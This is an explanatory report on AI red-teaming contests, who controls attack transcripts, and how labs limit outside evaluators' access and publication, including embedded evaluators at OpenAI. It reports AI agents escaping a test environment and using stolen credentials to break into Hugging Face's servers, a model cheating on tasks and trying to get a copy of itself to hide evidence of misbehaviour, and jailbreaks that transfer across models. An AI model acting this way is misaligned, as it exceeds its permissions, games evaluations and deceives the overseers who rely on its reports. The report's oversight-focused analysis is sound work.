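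Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Gray Swan also runs private arenas for labs, sometimes using models without safeguards, and that the vetted testers there sign non-disclosure agreements too.

A business that buys Gray Swan's services gets better terms than a contest entrant. Under Gray Swan's *Terms of Service* (2024), customers keep their inputs and own the outputs, as far as the law allows. But Gray Swan may use the inputs and outputs to develop and improve its services unless the customer has agreed otherwise with it. One customer's data could therefore help improve a safeguard that that customer's competitor buys. A large lab can presumably negotiate stricter terms.

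HackAPrompt, a 2023 contest, was designed to produce a public dataset. Prompt Labs told entrants in its *Challenge Rules* (2023) that it planned to open-source every submission. Schulhoff and colleagues reported in *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) that they had collected more than 600,000 prompts against three models. Schulhoff confirmed in *Announcing HackAPrompt 1.0* that the organisers had released an anonymised dataset. The HackAPrompt team has since published a second dataset with about 16,900 rows.

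In the table, "not public" marks terms that would be in the confidentiality agreement OpenAI's participants sign.

| | Gray Swan contest (2025 terms) | OpenAI biological bounty (2026) | Gray Swan customer terms (2024) | HackAPrompt (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Entrant confirms owning any copyright and licenses the entry | Not public | Customer owns inputs and outputs, as far as the law allows | Not stated |
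| Licence to train | Yes, as part of a licence for any purpose | Not public | Gray Swan may use both to improve its services, unless agreed otherwise | No express licence, but entrants accept open-sourcing |
| Retention | No limit stated | Not public | No period stated for inputs and outputs | No limit stated |
| Publication | Gray Swan and partners may share; entrants must wait for the prizes | Confidential | Both sides have confidentiality duties; Gray Swan may publish anonymised statistics | Organiser releases all entries without email addresses |
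| Payment to testers | Prizes | $25,000 for the first full success; smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion | Not covered; the customer pays Gray Swan | Prizes for the highest scorers |

The payments differ widely. The late-2025 contest had a prize pool of $40,000, or less than $5 per successful attack. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* counts 8.5 million conversations since September 2024 and just over $1 million in prizes, or roughly 12 cents per conversation. OpenAI's $25,000 buys something much harder to find, so the amounts aren't directly comparable. But a contest sponsor gets a large supply of transcripts for very little money, and most of the people who write them are never paid. Sponsors have recently contributed more. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI funded $300,000 in prizes for the contest Gray Swan launched in October 2026.

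### What "ownership" can mean

"Ownership" of a transcript can mean copyright, contractual rights, possession of a copy or control over personal data, and a different party can hold each of these.

Copyright initially belongs to whoever wrote the text, if the law protects it. A long, inventive prompt may qualify, but a single line probably won't. In the United States copyright requires a human author, so the model's replies may have no copyright owner. Other countries may treat them differently, and it is unsettled how much human involvement copyright requires. Gray Swan's lawyers seem to have allowed for this uncertainty. The company's contest terms refer to "any copyright applicable" to an entry, and its customer terms transfer Gray Swan's rights in the output "if any". Whether a company needs the copyright holder's permission to train on a text is also disputed.

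Contracts can settle much of this between the people who sign them, but they don't normally bind anyone else. An OpenAI participant could own the copyright in a prompt and still be barred by contract from publishing it. If someone leaked the prompt, OpenAI could pursue the person who broke the agreement but would have a harder time stopping others from using the prompt.

Vague permission can cause problems when others later want to reuse a dataset. HackAPrompt's entrants accepted a plan to open-source their work but granted no express copyright licence. A court would probably infer permission to publish, but the limits of that permission are less clear. The organisers of a 2024 contest stated their terms in the chat window. According to *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*, anyone who used the interface accepted that the organisers could use the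 conversations for research and might open-source them. The organisers then published the data under the MIT licence, so the terms for reuse are clear.

Having a copy of the transcripts often matters more than legally owning them, because whoever has a copy can train on it without outsiders noticing. An evaluator may be allowed to read transcripts but not take copies. Transluce has arranged for its staff to review many transcripts from OpenAI's earlier training and evaluation runs, but they will do so inside OpenAI, on devices that OpenAI provides. If OpenAI declines to let them see more, Transluce can report the refusal but can't override it.

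Data-protection law applies whoever owns the text. Testers sometimes type real names, addresses or health details into their prompts, and those details may be about someone who never agreed to any contest rules. Prompt Labs promised to leave out email addresses and other personal details that entrants submitted separately, but warned that it would release anything personal in the prompts. European law is stricter and treats data as anonymous only if nobody could reasonably identify the person, so the HackAPrompt data may still count as personal data in Europe. Under some conditions, people there can ask an organisation to delete their data. Deletion is feasible for a private archive, but nearly impossible once strangers have downloaded the file. How far the right extends to a model already trained on the data is unsettled.

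### How reuse spoils later tests

If a lab trains its model on recorded attacks, the model may pass a repeat of the test while remaining almost as vulnerable to new attacks. Suppose 20% of the attacks in a test succeed. The lab trains the model on the transcripts, and the evaluator then runs a new test with 700 of the old attacks and 300 new ones. If 1% of the old attacks and 18% of the new ones succeed, the overall rate falls to about 6%, which makes the model look more than three times as safe even though new attacks succeed almost as often as before.

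Reporting the two groups separately would reveal the problem, but the evaluator would also have to check that the groups were equally difficult, as with FrontierMath's holdout set.

Training on attacks can also make a model safer in general. Dziemian and colleagues found a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of the contest's 41 scenarios and on nine of its 13 models. A weakness that common is worth fixing, and a lab needs examples to fix it. But a model trained on attacks this similar can easily learn to resist their wording and still have the underlying weakness.

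A live contest resists this better than a fixed benchmark, because people change their attacks when the old ones stop working. Gray Swan also planned new scenarios for each round. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the lab Reflection AI, lists rounds in late 2025 and early 2026 and four more between April and August 2026. If Gray Swan shared data after every round, as it did after the late-2025 one, its partner labs could train their models on each round's data before the next. The next round would then be a fair test of whether their fixes work against determined people. The 2,679-attack benchmark is more exposed, because the partner labs already have the attacks that came from their own models and from open-weight ones.

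An evaluator could ask the lab to promise not to train on test data. OpenAI made such a promise about FrontierMath, but only verbally. Brundage and colleagues note that labs usually negotiate deep access case by case, under contracts whose terms are rarely public. Readers of a test result therefore usually can't tell whether the lab made such a promise, let alone kept it.

A complete ban on training on the attacks would also be odd. Unlike the answers to a maths benchmark, successful attacks reveal flaws that leave users exposed if the lab ignores them. It would make more sense for the evaluator to give the lab most of the attacks and hold back a random share for the next test. However, a lab that hosts the model would still have the held-back attacks in its logs.

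An evaluator could keep its held-back attacks out of the developer's logs by finding them on open-weight models it runs itself, but this probably wouldn't work well. In the late-2025 contest, attacks that had beaten the most robust models worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks found on weak models rarely worked on strong ones. The open-weight models were generally among the weaker ones. A strong closed model would therefore resist most attacks found on them even if its developer had fixed nothing, so the test would reveal little about whether the developer had fixed anything.

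### The case for keeping transcripts secret

The main security worry is that one published attack can work on many models, including ones released later. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier contest, run by Gray Swan with the AI Security Institute, in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts. The organisers made a benchmark from 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on newer models. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the contest. The organisers planned to keep the leaderboard private, partly to prevent misuse and partly to stop developers from overfitting to known attacks.

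The harm a transcript could do depends on its contents. A lab can often block an attack on a closed model once it knows about it, and publishing the attack is then less risky. But if the model answered a question about making a biological weapon, the answer stays dangerous after the lab has fixed the model. OpenAI therefore has a good reason to keep the outputs from its biological bounty secret. That reason hardly applies to a transcript of an agent mishandling an invented email in a simulated inbox.

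Publishing an attack can be safe for some companies' users but not for others', because developers of open-weight models can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. The 95 attacks Gray Swan published are harmless to the closed models it tried them on, but existing copies of Qwen will stay vulnerable to them. Publishing them was still reasonable, because they came from artificial scenarios and researchers need some real examples.

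Secrecy also helps Gray Swan's business. Its *Test Safety at Scale* advertises that a lab's model "gets tested against attacks that haven't been published yet". If Gray Swan released its whole archive, it would have less to sell. The security argument may still be right, but Gray Swan isn't a neutral judge of how much the public should see.

### The case for sharing them

Outsiders can't check the verdicts without transcripts. In most of the late-2025 contest's scenarios, a success required both a harmful action, which a program usually checked, and a score above 7 out of 10 from a judge model on criteria such as whether the agent's final answer concealed the attack. Dziemian and colleagues chose 7 based on experience with earlier contests and did not tune it on the new data. Someone with the transcripts could recount the successes at a threshold of 6 or 8 and see whether the ranking changed.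 Rerunning the attacks is a poor substitute because an attack that worked once may fail when repeated on the same model.

The ranking matters to the companies involved, and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were among the paper's co-authors. Anthropic also proposed the contest and advised on its design. Attackers succeeded least often against its Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). There is no sign that anyone favoured Anthropic, and entrants couldn't see which model they were attacking. But releasing the transcripts would let sceptics check the results.

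Sharing would also help developers and academics who aren't partners of a red-team firm. Determined attackers can find many of these weaknesses on their own, while a small company building an agent may not have the staff to look. The case for sharing is strongest for attacks already circulating and weakest for rare ones that took an expert weeks to find.

### Between secrecy and full release

Delaying the release of transcripts gives labs time to fix a weakness before others can read about it. The British research agency ARIA plans to build an arena for AI agents and to let anyone use its transcripts under a permissive licence "at some point". A fixed date would be better, since an organiser with no deadline can keep finding reasons to wait. Delay doesn't help with open-weight models that people have already downloaded, or with answers that stay dangerous after the weakness is fixed, so organisers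 would still have to remove some material.

A restricted archive would let approved researchers read transcripts without making them public. The US standards agency NIST sets mostly suitable conditions for the data in its generative AI challenges. Participants may use the data only for non-commercial research, can't pass it on, and must stop using it when the challenge ends. The last condition would be a mistake for attack transcripts, because people may want to check a finding years later.

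Gray Swan's offer to run its private benchmark on request is another compromise. Researchers can measure a new model this way, but they depend on Gray Swan to run the attacks and grade the results properly. The company also published the test software, so researchers can try their own attacks in the same scenarios.

Labs can also share a summary of an attack without the attack itself. In 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks, arguing that labs and governments had no consistent way to describe them to each other. In November the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system modelled on the one security experts use for software flaws. The system grades jailbreaks by how much capability they unlock, how widely they work and how easy they are to use, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). A government could use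 such ratings to identify urgent problems. But a lab that assigns its own ratings has a reason to choose low ones, and nobody can check them without seeing the transcripts.

The two government institutes could do some of that checking now, because they already have the full data from the late-2025 contest. They could regrade a random sample of the attempts, publish how often they disagreed with the original verdicts, and keep the attacks private.

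## How far can a lab limit what an evaluator sees and publishes?

A lab can refuse to let an evaluator test an unreleased model, whereas anyone who holds a set of attack transcripts can recheck them at any time. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. The decision raised fears in Britain that only Washington would get to review frontier models.

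A lab that agrees to a test still chooses which version of the model to supply and for how long. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If something breaks during a test that short, the evaluator may not have time to repair its harness and start again. The lab also decides how much to reveal about the model's training, its safeguards and the lab's own test results. It often reviews the evaluator's draft, and it later decides whether to invite the evaluator back.

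The hope of another invitation can influence an evaluator even if the contract leaves it free to publish. In early 2026 METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess whether AI agents inside the labs could start running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* openly describes the compromises. METR let any company leave the pilot without public notice, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, partly because its work depends on good relations with the labs. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Readers can't tell whether an evaluator with no relationships to protect would have left them out too.

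METR has published unfavorable findings about a lab and still been allowed back. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated AI research did not adequately support its own conclusion. For example, METR thought a survey about model use provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Three months later, Anthropic let METR begin a much deeper study. This is only one case, though, and METR is probably harder to replace than most evaluators.

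### Levels of access

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can comply with the EU's AI law, calls for giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access, each matching one of the Code's descriptions of appropriate practice.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Matching phrase in the Code | When it might suit |
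|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | "best practice" | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | "the state of the art" | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box, including further training | Comprehensive | "more innovative" processes | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

The phrases are a little confusing because "best practice" is the lowest level. Charnock and colleagues treat time as a separate part of access, ranging from no time before release to more than 20 working days.

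Charnock and colleagues also draw the line between black-box and grey-box access in a different place from Brundage and colleagues, who count seeing the model's chain of thought as grey-box. Charnock and colleagues count it as black-box, along with using versions whose safeguards are off, because neither exposes the model's internal activity. Under this scheme, METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol was black-box, even though it was far deeper than most evaluators get. Two people could therefore describe the same test quite differently, so a report that lists exactly what the lab supplied is more useful than one that gives only the access level.

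Deeper access should make an evaluator less likely to miss a dangerous capability and, with more time and context, less likely to exaggerate one. But the levels only describe access. They don't require a lab to grant it, and they don't cover what the evaluator may publish.

### OpenAI's approval of the GPT-5.6 Sol report

METR's June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how an evaluator can have good access and still depend on the lab's figures. METR tried to measure the model's "time horizon", the length of task (judged by how long it takes a skilled person) that a model completes half the time. The answer depended on how METR treated the model's cheating:

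- If cheating counted as failure, the time horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- If it counted as success, the estimate was over 270 hours.
- If METR discarded those attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI also told METR about internal incidents it could hardly have discovered from outside, including attempts by the model to have another copy of itself hide evidence of misbehaviour.

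OpenAI had to approve the post, but METR said they had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check it for confidential information and not judge METR's conclusions about risk. METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. It was also free to publish anything that depended only on public information.

OpenAI did not use all of its power under the contract, which legally allowed it to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The informal understanding held for a report that was mostly reassuring about catastrophic risk, but nobody knows whether it would have held if METR had concluded that the model was too dangerous to release.

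### Anthropic's redactions

METR used a different arrangement to assess how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. As usual, METR took free tokens, mostly for analysing data, but no payment.

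METR published its findings on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. That range is METR's judgement of all the evidence, not a statistical confidence interval.

METR's main benchmark measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into one score. METR calculated that scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but called this substantially uncertain.

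Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow further acceleration. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions freely.

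Anthropic also narrowed the scope of METR's review. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Readers know about it only because METR disclosed it.

Comparing the assessment with METR's other work in 2026 suggests that a lab's formal power to remove material is a poor predictor of how much it will remove.

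| METR report | What the lab or labs could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with four labs, February to March | Withdraw silently; redact or anonymise their own non-public information; no right to approve the public report | METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Approve the post | No change to conclusions or tone |
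| Review of Anthropic's report on misalignment risk, October | Veto publication or redact any part | No redactions; minor changes after feedback |
| Acceleration at Anthropic, November | Redact any non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence removed |

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) explains that Anthropic had more power over the October review than over the November assessment. Anthropic still redacted nothing from the October review, which was fairly light and based only on its internal risk report. The November assessment used far more secret data, so there was more for Anthropic to remove. Deeper access will probably often improve the evaluator's judgement while leaving readers able to check a smaller share of the evidence behind it.

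### What Anthropic told the public and what it told METR

METR also read the private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, so it could compare that version with the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the difference. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

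METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording accurately described Anthropic's central estimate, but a reader could reasonably have taken it to mean 1.3 or 1.5, and would not have guessed that Anthropic thought the speed-up might already have passed two.

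The wording mattered because Anthropic uses the speed of AI research to judge how much risk its models pose. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but it also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### What disclosing a redaction achieves

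METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's own findings depended significantly on the missing material. Such a right makes it harder for a lab to pass off a heavily edited report as complete. It also lets readers put less weight on conclusions whose evidence they can't see, and puts some public pressure on the lab to redact less.

Disclosure can also prompt someone with more authority to ask for the evidence. After METR published, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the full report. Anthropic refused on 4 December. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, wrote in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. White also accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others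 to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, under the same title, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne argued that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the material but doesn't prevent Anthropic from showing it to a committee in confidence.

Even when an evaluator can disclose redactions, readers can't check the redacted evidence or be sure which way it points. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR to be implying that it has a stronger case for acceleration than it could publish. That may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might interpret that evidence differently, but they can't examine it.

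Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, raised a similar problem in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra argues that the science of loss-of-control risk is too young for anyone to develop safety standards from opaque judgement. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. An auditor can often keep a client's records private because other auditors would apply much the same rules to them. An AI evaluator may have to invent the method as well as apply it, so other researchers need to see more of the evidence.

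A second trusted reader can help. For Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage risk, METR read the unredacted version and told the public that the redactions were justified on balance and accurately marked. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR has publicly done the same for the November assessment. A second reader also needs to check the text that wasn't redacted, because its wording can conceal something important, as "not yet by a factor of 2" did.

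### The labs' reasons

Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This is more persuasive than most appeals to trade secrets, because competitors would want estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, and publishing them might worsen the acceleration METR was investigating. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that some safety information could help malicious actors.

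Access creates risks even before publication. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator can work out parts of a model's architecture from the probabilities it assigns to words. Someone who learns how a safety filter works could help attackers get past it. Evaluators who work with several labs could also accidentally carry know-how from one to another.

Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key for using public models and spent a substantial amount of its credits. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an entry point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near misses.

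Charnock and colleagues think labs can probably manage most of these risks with methods other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms and records of who opened which file. These methods protect secrets while the evaluator works, but they help less with publication, where somebody has to decide whether a fact is too sensitive to publish.

At present, the lab usually decides what an evaluator can see and publish, and it has other interests in that decision. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's assessment appeared. The planned sale could have influenced the redactions in either direction, since investors might welcome faster research while regulators might worry about it. A contract could limit redactions to trade secrets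 and security risks, and let a neutral expert settle disputes. OpenAI's informal understanding with METR already came close to that limit on redactions, and writing it into the contract would have added little burden if OpenAI intended to honor it.

### Testing without the lab's permission

A researcher can avoid these negotiations by testing a released model through an ordinary account. Nobody at the lab reviews the draft, but the test is weaker because safeguards may hide what the model can do and request limits may leave too few results for reliable statistics.

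The researcher may also lose their account. Labs' terms of service commonly forbid attempts to get around safeguards, and a lab may be unable to tell a researcher's attack from a criminal's, particularly if the researcher hasn't identified themselves. A ban can stop a study halfway, and a cautious university may not start one under the threat of a lawsuit. Researchers who expect a ban or a lawsuit may choose less risky topics.

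*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that labs offer two protections to people doing safety research in good faith. A lab would promise not to sue researchers who followed accepted rules for reporting vulnerabilities (a legal safe harbour) and not to suspend their accounts for the research (a technical one). An independent body could approve researchers in advance, or suspended researchers could have a fair way to appeal.

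The difficult part is deciding who is acting in good faith. Criminals could call themselves researchers, so a lab can't ignore every attack from someone who claims to be testing. But a lab that decides alone could exclude its harshest critics, which is why independent approval matters. A promise from a lab also wouldn't bind prosecutors or other companies, or give anyone access to an unreleased model or a version without safeguards. It would mainly protect the right to publish for people who already have the least access.

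### Do labs act on what evaluators find?

Publishing a finding does not make a lab respond to it. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center looked for public evidence that labs had responded to evaluators' findings. They collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, covering March 2023 to August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings in them.

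They classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under the labs' own safety frameworks. For 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk, the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response. A response counted only if it was a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company explicitly linked it to the finding.

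This test is demanding, so the 86% may include findings that labs acted on. A lab may fix a weakness without announcing it, or announce the fix without crediting the evaluator. A fix like the one OpenAI made to GPT-6.2 Astra after SecureBio's warning would count under the Belfer Center's definition only if the company itself documented it and tied it to the finding. Some findings from the summer of 2026 may also have been too recent for a public response.

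But the labs could easily have produced the missing evidence by listing in their system cards each serious outside finding, what they changed in response, and whether the evaluator had retested it. They could usually do this without revealing how an attack worked. When they don't, outsiders can't tell whether the lab fixed the problem.

The researchers found documented effects on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action by a government.

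## Are evaluators who work inside the labs more independent?

Much of the evidence about whether a lab has fixed a problem is in its internal records. An embedded evaluator, who works inside a lab with access to its systems and staff, could check those records directly. In autumn 2026 the leaders of several labs backed the idea, and OpenAI began a pilot with four organisations.

### What tests of a finished model miss

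Evaluators have mostly tested the final checkpoint, the version of a model that a lab is about to release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this isn't enough.

First, labs use their models internally, often long before release, and a misaligned model could do serious damage during that time, such as running copies of itself without permission or tampering with the training of its successor. Second, the risk depends on the company's procedures as well as on the model. A test of the model alone can't show whether the lab's monitors cover every place where the model runs, or what staff do when they see something worrying. Third, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

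Apollo Research's main example is the Hugging Face incident. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the agents used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers and get information they needed for a task. Apollo Research argues that no test of a final checkpoint could have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

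The argument about timing is hard to dispute, since a test of a finished model can't prevent harm that happens before the model is finished. But an embedded evaluator might not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI's own staff had at least as much access as any outsider could expect, and the agents still got out. Embedded evaluators would have less reason to hurry than staff, and could tell the public what had gone wrong. Embedding should also help with models that recognise tests, because records of ordinary internal use show how a model behaves when nobody is testing it.

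Late testing is still worth doing. SecureBio found the weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra's own safeguards less than a month before release, and OpenAI had time to fix it. Apollo Research also has a commercial interest in the argument, since it sells evaluations and was already preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

### The September pledges and the open letter

The details of the Hugging Face attack alarmed many people in the field, and Anthropic said it would let outside evaluators work inside the company. On 12 September Sam Altman responded with a similar promise for OpenAI. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes him as saying that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems. Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also called for embedded evaluators.

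On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, set out what they thought such promises should involve. Their open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), has five conditions:

1. **Independence.** Labs should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it. Payment should never depend on the findings, and the evaluator should keep full editorial control.
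2. **Several viewpoints.** Each lab should embed more than one organisation and let them publish their disagreements with each other and with the lab's staff.
3. **Transparency.** Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms, and speak to the lab's board without a filter. Redactions should be time-limited and protect only intellectual property, customers' data, privacy, security and public safety.
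4. **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators need protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that would survive an unflattering report.
5. **Access.** Evaluators should see what the lab's senior staff would see if they were doing the same risk assessment, apart from sensitive data about customers and others. They should also be able to talk to staff one to one.

Several signatories run or work for evaluators, including Transluce, FAR.AI and METR, so they were partly asking for better terms for themselves. But the conditions would also restrict evaluators. Taken literally, the ban on other business would exclude a firm that also builds safeguards for the lab it is assessing. The signatories see embedding as a supplement to public transparency and wider access for other researchers, not a replacement.

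Four days later OpenAI published its own principles. Constantin reported that OpenAI wants outsiders to examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. Assessors would check whether the evidence is sound, whether staff followed the conditions in the safety case, and whether training rewards deception or getting around restrictions. The assessments would cover training, testing, internal use and public release, so their scope on paper was about as broad as Apollo Research could have wanted.

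### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced the pilot on 16 November. It promised the assessors some of the internal resources its own researchers use, depending on what each assessment needed. These could include model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff.

METR has the broadest technical assignment. It will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, METR will set its own priorities within the agreed limits. It can question versions of the model from different points in the run, read records of the model's attempts and see what OpenAI's monitors flagged. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a separate test of the monitors.

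Goodfire will mostly help OpenAI's own researchers debug training. Apollo Research and Transluce have published the most detail about their terms, and their pilots are quite different.

| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Time and staff | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December; number of staff not stated |
| Main question | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would safeguards detect it? | How well do OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting loopholes to earn rewards)? |
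| Models | Selected released and unreleased models and checkpoints | A handful, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Records | Relevant training data, test results and monitoring records | Selected internal tests, many transcripts and safety-case documents |
| Talking to employees | Pre-approved employees; Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others | The published terms don't mention interviews |
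| Redaction | OpenAI may request it for confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Planned reports | Two | One, covering released models only |

Apollo Research will spend about 24 person-months at OpenAI if all six of its people work full-time. METR spent roughly six person-months at Anthropic between August and October. Transluce's work lasts six weeks, including the Christmas holidays, and Transluce describes it as a first step. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow up in early 2027 with a fuller assessment and deeper access, but they haven't settled the details.

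Transluce and its staff take no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies the devices and a workspace. OpenAI must approve each member of the Transluce team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. These checks are sensible, but being able to reject individuals also lets a lab keep out someone it finds difficult.

If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce goes first to its contact at the company. It can then appeal to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also go to the committee directly. The committee will receive the unredacted findings.

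That matters a great deal because Transluce may examine an internal-only model but may not publish any results about it. The main reason for putting evaluators inside a lab is that dangerous behaviour can appear before release, yet the public won't see this part of Transluce's work. The committee will see it and can stop a release, but if the committee did nothing, outsiders might never know there had been anything to act on.

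Apollo Research faces a different restriction. It can't publish anything an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo Research can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from having an employee's offhand or mistaken remark published. It also makes it hardest to publish the most useful thing an employee could reveal, which is a problem that left no written trace.

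### How close this is to employee-level access

None of the four appears to have the access Altman promised. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot and the choice of assessors but thinks OpenAI has retreated from Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the pilot as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, a separate set of promises, and did not mention the pledge.

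Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have real permission to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Von Arx considers interviews important because employees point out what outsiders are missing. OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

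Some limits are reasonable. A new employee at a lab doesn't normally see everything either, and Slack messages would include personal matters and customers' data. The open letter allows an exception for customers' data. But employees can usually ask a colleague a question without telling management first, and Apollo Research often can't.

A more serious disagreement became public in early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo Research's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". According to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026), Mark Chen, who leads research at OpenAI, said this mischaracterised the initial access the company had intended to give. Chen also said OpenAI was disappointed by what it saw as an attempt to influence a decision while talks were continuing.

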